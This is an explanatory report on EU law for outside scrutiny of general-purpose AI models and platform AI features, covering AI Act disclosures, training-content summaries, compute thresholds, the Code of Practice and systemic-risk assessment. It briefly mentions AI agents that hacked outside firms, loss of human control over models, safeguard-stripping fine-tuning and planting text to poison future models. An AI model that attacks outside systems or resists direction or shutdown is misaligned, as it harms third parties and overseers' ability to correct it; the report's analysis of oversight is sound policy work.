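# Legal mechanisms for outside scrutiny of general-purpose AI models and AI systems on large platforms

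## What is outside scrutiny of AI, and which laws provide for it?

Outside scrutiny of AI means that people independent of an AI company can find out what its models and products do, and can check the company's statements about them. For years, companies largely decided how much to reveal. Two European Union laws have since made part of this scrutiny compulsory. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI products and the large models underneath them. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online services and puts its strictest duties on the biggest platforms and search engines. The United Kingdom, several US states and the US federal government also have rules or programmes, but the EU's go furthest. The EU laws also apply to companies outside Europe. For example, the *EU AI Act* (2024) applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

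### The model, the system and the platform feature

Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce new text. The company sells a phone app with a chatbot that runs on this model. A social network also builds the chatbot into its service, where people can use it in their feeds and private messages. The law treats the model, the app and the social network's feature separately, even though users may notice no difference between the app and the feature.

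The model is the trained network. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. According to the Act's *Recital 97*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The app is such a system, since it adds a chat window, standing instructions and usually some filters. It counts as a general-purpose AI system under the Act's *Recital 100* because it can serve many purposes.

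Inside the social network, the chatbot is still an AI system, but it is also a feature of a platform with its own ranking, advertising and user base. The network's choices determine whether teenagers can reach the chatbot and whether its answers spread through the feed. A tester who examines only the model will learn nothing about either. Likewise, a study of the feature may reveal very little about whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power company.

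A "provider" is the company that places a model, system or service on the market and bears the legal duties for it. Here the AI company is the provider of the model and the app, and the network is the provider of the social media service.

### The two laws and who enforces them

The Digital Services Act, the older of the two laws, entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online, a documentation service. Its strictest duties apply to designated services, which are platforms and search engines that the European Commission has singled out for their size. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The Commission named the first 19 in April 2023, including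 Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google Search. WhatsApp was added in January 2026 because of its Channels feature, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. A chatbot inside a large social network is therefore covered as part of that network, but a stand-alone app is covered only if it counts as a platform or search engine itself, and it is a question whether ChatGPT does. The Commission shares enforcement with a national coordinator in each member state.

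The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but its *Article 113* delayed the article on fines for those providers. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In the year before that, its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from providers and discussed their practices with them. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and still treats them as its first tool, with formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient.

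The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month into AI agents that hacked outside firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

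The AI Office and national authorities divide responsibility for AI systems, as distinct from models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division for the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as the app in the example, and systems that form part of a designated service, such as the chatbot in the social network. If a small firm licensed the model and built its own app, a national authority would be responsible instead.

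This makes one institution, the Commission, responsible for a great deal. Bertuzzi points out in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that it has limited resources and competes with private companies for scarce AI talent. The Commission has therefore turned to outsiders, including specialised AI safety firms and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

### How outsiders get to look

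The simplest mechanism is disclosure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for authorities or for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Since August 2026, chatbot providers must also tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The general public receives only part of this information, mainly the training summary and the notices on the product.

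A second mechanism requires companies to assess the risks of their own products. This duty applies to providers of the most capable models under the AI Act and to providers of designated services under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Providers of designated services must assess risks at least once a year and before they launch any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The pre-launch assessment, called an ad hoc risk assessment, is the one that could cover a new chatbot before it reaches users. The Digital Services Act also requires a yearly independent audit.

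Regulators can also examine AI models directly. The AI Office may request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. How much an evaluator can find depends heavily on the kind of access they have. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

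Finally, the Digital Services Act lets independent researchers apply to a national coordinator for non-public data from a designated service. Once approved, a vetted researcher could use this data to study, for example, how a social network's chatbot answers questions about an election.

These mechanisms serve different audiences. A novelist can read the training summary to learn what kinds of text went into a model, but the summary will not help an official judge the model's hacking ability. Authorities can compel answers and impose penalties, but they are short of specialists and must keep much of what they learn confidential. Academics and professional testers have the skills, and often the freedom to publish, but they depend on others to give them access.

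### Why a company's own account is not enough

A provider knows its product better than anyone, so scrutiny naturally begins with its own assessment. But the provider also chooses which tests to run and how to measure and describe the results, and it loses money if they are bad. Even an honest provider may miss problems it did not think to test for.

Platforms have the longest record of outside scrutiny. In late 2024, nineteen services designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) published their first risk assessments and audits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called them an important step, since major platforms had never before reported on their contribution to systemic harms in the EU. The assessments were hard to compare, however. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* found that the companies had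 used inconsistent methods and made little effort to define systemic risk.

The official overview that followed also did not provide an independent check. It relied on data from the platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*, yet it judged their handling of the risks to be generally effective. A critique, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), called it largely a descriptive compilation. A regulator who summarises companies' descriptions of a problem and their evidence of having dealt with it has not verified either.

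AI models pose the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for instance, how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic partly support their objection, because it had to ask the companies, among other things, how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

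### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both laws use "systemic risk" for the large-scale harms that companies must assess, but they apply the term to different things. The AI Act defines it in Article 3(65), while the Digital Services Act lists four categories of systemic risk in Article 34 without defining the term. CMPF, a media freedom research centre at the European University Institute, sets out these categories.

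| | AI Act, Article 3(65) | Digital Services Act, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | The "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones | The design or functioning of a service and its related systems, including algorithms, or people's use of it |
| Harm in question | A significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale across the value chain | (a) illegal content; (b) harm to fundamental rights; (c) harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; (d) gender-based violence and harm to public health, well-being and minors |
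| Who must assess it | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of all designated services |

Under the AI Act, whether a model belongs in the top tier depends on what it can do compared with its rivals. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate one. The harms the Commission has in mind include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under the Digital Services Act, the quality of the model hardly matters. A cheap, outdated chatbot can create a systemic risk if a network with 100 million users puts its false answers about voting dates at the top of the feed. A frontier model that only a few banks use may never be part of a designated service, but its provider must still assess it under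 the AI Act.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both cover manipulation and fundamental rights, so one chatbot can require two assessments, although recital 118 of the AI Act presumes in some cases that work done under the Digital Services Act is enough. Views also differ on what the AI Office should look at first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control, while the open letter that Uuk summarises puts those dangers first.

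The Digital Services Act does not define the term. The DSA Observatory warns that a single interested party could therefore come to control the term's meaning, and that narrow early readings could become hard to undo. The platforms are well placed to supply such readings because they write the first assessments.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states its duties for model providers in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

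The Code is voluntary, but signing it has legal effects. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, and may face more requests for information and access to its models. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the European think tank interface, adds that the Code indicates how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, so even non-signatories have a reason to study it.

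A provider can rely on the Code's measures as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still find that the provider has not carried them out. Recital 117 of the EU AI Act attaches a presumption of compliance to European harmonised standards, the formal technical norms that may one day cover the same ground. Some commentary overstates the benefit of signing the Code. Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*, a law firm's article, tells companies that signing should bring a presumption of compliance. The Commission can also approve a code by a binding act, giving it general validity within the Union, a step beyond finding it adequate.

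Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list showed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The number can change, because companies may withdraw at any time and new names can take a while to appear. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

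Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Both companies have put their chatbots into large social networks, Meta AI into Facebook and Instagram and Grok into X. For the products closest to the example in this section, the AI Office therefore cannot rely on the full Code and has to work out from each company's own documents how it claims to comply.

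## What must developers disclose about a general-purpose model, and who gets to read it?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce four documents, but only the summary of training content has to be public. Most of the rest goes to business customers or, on request, to authorities.

### The four duties

The technical documentation is the fullest account of a model that Article 53 requires. It covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the minimum content "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This includes the model's tasks, release date, architecture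 and number of parameters, as well as its training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed account of their evaluations and of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Companies that build on the model get a shorter list of information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data, but not evaluation results, computing power or energy. The article also requires that the information give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, but it protects the provider's trade secrets. The European Commission announced in August 2026 that the AI Office runs a complaints channel for companies that think their supplier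 has told them too little.

EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. The copyright policy must set out how the provider identifies and respects these opt-outs, but Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy.

Providers must write the public summary using a template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a six-page form in three parts. The first identifies the provider and model and gives the rough amount of each kind of data. The second lists the sources, which are divided into public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by other AI models). The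 third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. A provider must post the summary on its website and on every public channel that distributes the model, no later than when the model reaches the EU market, according to *Just in time*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the form's requirement to list the "top 10 percent" of sources.

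| Item | The public | Companies building on the model | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | No | No | On request |
| Information for integration (Annex XII) | No | Yes | On request |
| Copyright policy | No duty to publish | No duty to share | On request |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework and model report (Code signatories, systemic risk only) | A summary, where necessary | The same summary | Yes, the AI Office |

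### What the Code adds

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) record the contents of both annexes in a single questionnaire, the *Model Documentation Form*, which is part of the code's transparency chapter. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies, and there is no column for the public. Under the form, signatories should give downstream companies their items without waiting for a request. Authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office has made a request that states its legal basis and purpose, so a national authority has to go through the AI Office.

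Signatories whose models carry systemic risk also write a safety framework, which describes how the company manages such risks in general, and a model report, which applies the framework to one model. The Code's safety and security chapter requires them to publish summaries of both, but only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The company initially judges what is necessary. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the published summary of the model report must still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level.

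### Open models, and what authorities must keep secret

Providers of open models do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, which makes sense because people cannot get a list of training sources from a model's weights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

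Some developers may think they qualify for the open-source exemption when they do not. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, point out that uploading a model to Hugging Face is not enough, because a licence that restricts use rules out the exemption. They also found a developer who claimed that the rules for general-purpose models did not apply because training took fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, and the Act's definition contains no such threshold.

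The confidentiality rule in Article 78 covers whatever authorities obtain under Article 53. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. They can use the material in an investigation, but an academic or journalist is unlikely to get a model's technical documentation from the AI Office.

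### Labels for users

Article 50 requires simpler disclosures for ordinary users. Besides the notice that they are talking to a machine, people must see a label on deepfakes, meaning images, video or audio that someone has generated or altered with AI to look real. The label does not cover how the provider trained or tested the model. AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can detect, and systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add them. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate code of practice on labelling by August, according to the European Commission.

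### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to run, scores AI companies each year out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use the models after release. Scores varied widely among the 13 companies, with IBM at the top and three clusters at around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford University, 2025).

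The fall may be smaller than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so even Meta's drop from 60 to 31 does not compare like with like. That edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores rest partly on the companies' own reports. Seven companies submitted one and the Index team prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

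The Index also cannot show whether Article 53 works, though it can serve as a baseline. The models in the Index, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, all came out before the article took effect in August 2025, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

A study by staff at Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and identity-technology company, came closer to testing the Act's own requirements. For *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) turned the Code's transparency chapter and documentation form into 21 questions and looked for public answers about 39 models between March and May 2026. Most questions were scored from zero to two, with a maximum total of 42, and the models scored between 18 and 38. Basic facts such as name, architecture and access were usually available. But the models averaged only 11.5% of the possible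 points on computing power and energy, and providers had published no training-energy figure for 84.6% of them.

Dalerci and colleagues found that developers who had signed the Code scored only slightly higher overall than the others, mainly because they published more guidance on use and deployment. The Code commits signatories to share most of these items with authorities and customers, not with the public, so the scores do not mean that signatories were breaking their promises. But a town council comparing models before it buys one may have only the public documents to rely on.

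People who share models online rarely mention the Act in their documentation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million repository cards on Hugging Face, the pages that describe models, datasets and applications, and found that 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned it. The search covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Of those 1,394 cards, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two. These statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had complied.

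The percentage is not a compliance rate, because most uploads to Hugging Face are probably not general-purpose models, and a developer can meet the duties without naming the Act. Outsiders also do little to police the site. The study found only 15 discussions that alleged a violation, and one user had opened ten of them.

### The training summaries

The summary is the only document that anyone can check for, but for months few developers published one. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Google launched Gemini 3 that November, each with only a very brief description of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The researchers could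 grade only five documents, and one, for Microsoft's Phi-4, was not labelled as a summary under the Act. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that the leading developers had still published nothing to assess.

On 7 August, after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 public summaries and judged 20 to be missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, it had found 80 summaries and judged 46 to be missing (*GPAI Training Transparency*). Between the two counts, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The threat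 of fines probably led some companies to publish, since the largest did so only as enforcement approached. The numbers of published and missing summaries also rose because companies kept releasing models.

The lab grades summaries using the method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. Evaluators go through 242 checks, score each one as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and give more weight to the important ones. Each summary gets a transparency grade for whether its information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade for whether people can find and understand it. Small or publicly funded developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, get the best grades. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI has a grade above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

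A poor grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the method counts optional fields as if they were mandatory. A developer can also do well because it has little to declare. Bria AI earned a B+ and an A for an image model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details. The evaluators also have no access to the training data, so they cannot check whether the document they grade is true.

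They still found specific gaps. In August, the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawls, although the template has a field for them. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which edition they had used, so nobody could look up the pages it contained. In Phi-4's document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information.

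### What an outsider can learn about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. The summary has some practical value. ChatGPT users learn that OpenAI may have trained the model on their conversations, depending on their settings. Website owners learn the name of the crawler, GPTBot, and that OpenAI designed it to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site sets limits for crawlers. Researchers learn that older OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6, generated some of the training data.

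The quantities are less informative because developers report them in bands, and the top bands have no upper limit. OpenAI ticked the top band for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

A novelist cannot tell from OpenAI's completed template whether the model learned from her books. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories and "document-hosting and sharing services", but gives no addresses. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, without specifying the edition, and does not name the partners that gave it private data. It says it uses a US government list of piracy sites "as a signal" when deciding what to leave out, but not which sites it left out.

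In its summary, OpenAI says the crawling ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, starting more than two years before the company existed. GPTBot, the only crawler listed, dates from 2023, and OpenAI does not say in the summary who collected the earlier material. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold information about their models. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets". A rival that knew which sources a company had used, in what proportions and with what filters, could avoid many expensive experiments. xAI has made this argument in court against a California law that requires a similar summary, claiming that the law violates the US Constitution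 by forcing it to give up trade secrets and compelling it to speak. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026 and xAI is appealing, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). A full account of a model's safeguards could also help people get around them, and a precise list of crawled sites would show an attacker where to plant text that corrupts the next model.

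The template already allows for these concerns. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed requiring exact figures for the size and make-up of datasets, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it objects that the AI Office settled for broad ranges. The details the researchers miss most in the published summaries are also hard to defend as secrets. Naming the edition of Common Crawl reveals little more than a date, and a crawler that identifies itself leaves its name in the logs of every site it visits. Secrecy is easier to defend for full lists of domains, since they reveal more about a company's choices.

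Orr argues that copyright lawsuits have given developers another reason to be vague, and the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it read in August mentioned the data sources at issue in such cases. Fear of being sued is an understandable but weak reason to withhold information here, because under recital 107 of the Act, the summary should help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights.

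Orr also doubts that longer lists would be enough. A list of contents does not show why a company chose one source over another, or how its crawler decides which pages to collect first. Such decisions can make a model over-represent older, well-linked, English-language sites. Explanations of these decisions are closer to protected know-how than a list of domains is, so the case for keeping them from rivals is stronger. Annex XI already requires providers to document their key design choices and the reasons for them, but only the authorities can request this documentation.

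## How must a developer assess the systemic risks of its own model?

Besides documenting their models, providers of the most capable ones must work out what large-scale harm a model could cause, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The provider does most of this work itself and sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. The AI Office then reviews the result.

### How a model enters the top tier

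The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026) places a model in the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes them from computing power, with a threshold of 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The Commission must adjust this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

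The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that computing power is an imperfect measure. Its advantage is that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

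6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

This is 80% above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The rule also fits an example from the guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

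The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training ends because companies plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main training run starts. In the example, the provider would report 1.8 × 10^25 operations and explain how it reached that number. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold should track its actual computing use in case the total rises.

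A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the top tier despite crossing the threshold. It must support this with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the standard rises as models improve. The provider cannot rely on good safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must manage. The provider must meet all the top-tier duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

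The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the criteria include the model's number of users, its access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to report a model that meets the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models in the top tier while protecting trade secrets.

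### What the calculation misses

The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. Developers also use a great deal of computing power in later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to develop a model after the main run as part of the same model, and the threshold applies to the combined total for all stages. The model that needed 9.6 × 10^24 operations would exceed the threshold if later training added 5%.

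Even the full total of training compute is an incomplete measure of a model's capabilities. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which adds nothing to that total. Better methods and data can also make a smaller model as capable as a larger one. Such a model would legally have high-impact capabilities, but under the guidelines, only the computing threshold and a related rule for modified models currently trigger the duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to find the model itself.

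Other companies can also change a model without entering the top tier. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 6 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

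Specialised models such as ESM3, a family of protein-design models made by EvolutionaryScale, raise a harder problem. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that such models could help someone develop a biological weapon and that their providers should have to assess this risk. They judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and no experiment supports them. Some other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the danger.

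ESM3 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but the bigger obstacle to classifying it as a model with systemic risk is that the Act reserves this category for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a general-purpose model must normally be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act itself is less restrictive. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences. They still conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The disagreement is over whether a model that can do many different things within a single science is general.

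The paper probably overstates the computation used to train the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download and which is the paper's greatest concern. It gives the total as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but it also reports 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb imply only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version also falls short of the 10^23 operations that the guidelines use as a first test of whether a model is general-purpose.

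The Commission could still act without new legislation. The guidelines accept that, in exceptional cases, a model can miss the usual criteria and still be general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 and then revise the guidelines. They also suggest using other laws, such as export controls, or amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longest, but the Commission would not have to stretch the word "general" to cover a protein model.

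### From the framework to the model report

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article sets no level of acceptable risk.

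The Code's safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. A signatory completes the whole procedure at least once before putting a model on the market, and again if something important changes.

The company first writes a safety framework that sets out what level of risk it accepts and who is responsible. It also chooses points during development at which it will run quicker tests, for example after a certain amount of training, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

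Next, the company identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must assess these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for weaknesses in software.
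- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The developer then analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, tracing the steps that could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. One possible test is a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions can miss unexpected behaviour. The final estimate can be a label such as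 "moderate" instead of a number.

The company compares the results with the criteria in its framework to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and people may find ways around its safeguards. If the risks are too high, the company must not go ahead as planned. It must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the release, or withdraw a model already on the market, as necessary, and then repeat the assessment.

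Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving only vetted users access at first. The company must also protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, it must design its security to withstand insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It does not need this protection for a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

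In a model report to the AI Office, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. The report includes the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It also contains any available reports from outside evaluators and a broad outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

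The company should give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. The procedure does not require the AI Office to approve the model's release. After the release, the company monitors how people use the model, and it usually has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

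A company can skip some steps, such as publishing a summary of the model report, if its new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater risk. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the procedure, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

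### Who sets the thresholds?

The Code leaves the most important threshold to the company.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which four risks every signatory must assess | The Code's drafters |
| Which other systemic risks the model poses | The company |
| How much risk is acceptable | The company |
| Whether the model stays within that limit | The company, sometimes with results from outside evaluators |
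| Whether the company has met its legal duties | The AI Office, subject to the EU courts |

The European Commission's Code restricts the company's choice by requiring it to define measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The company must also justify how it uses the tiers. But the Code doesn't set the tiers itself, so two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions about whether to go ahead and both comply. A company must state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead, but it does not have to consult them.

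### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. These run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. The provider must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

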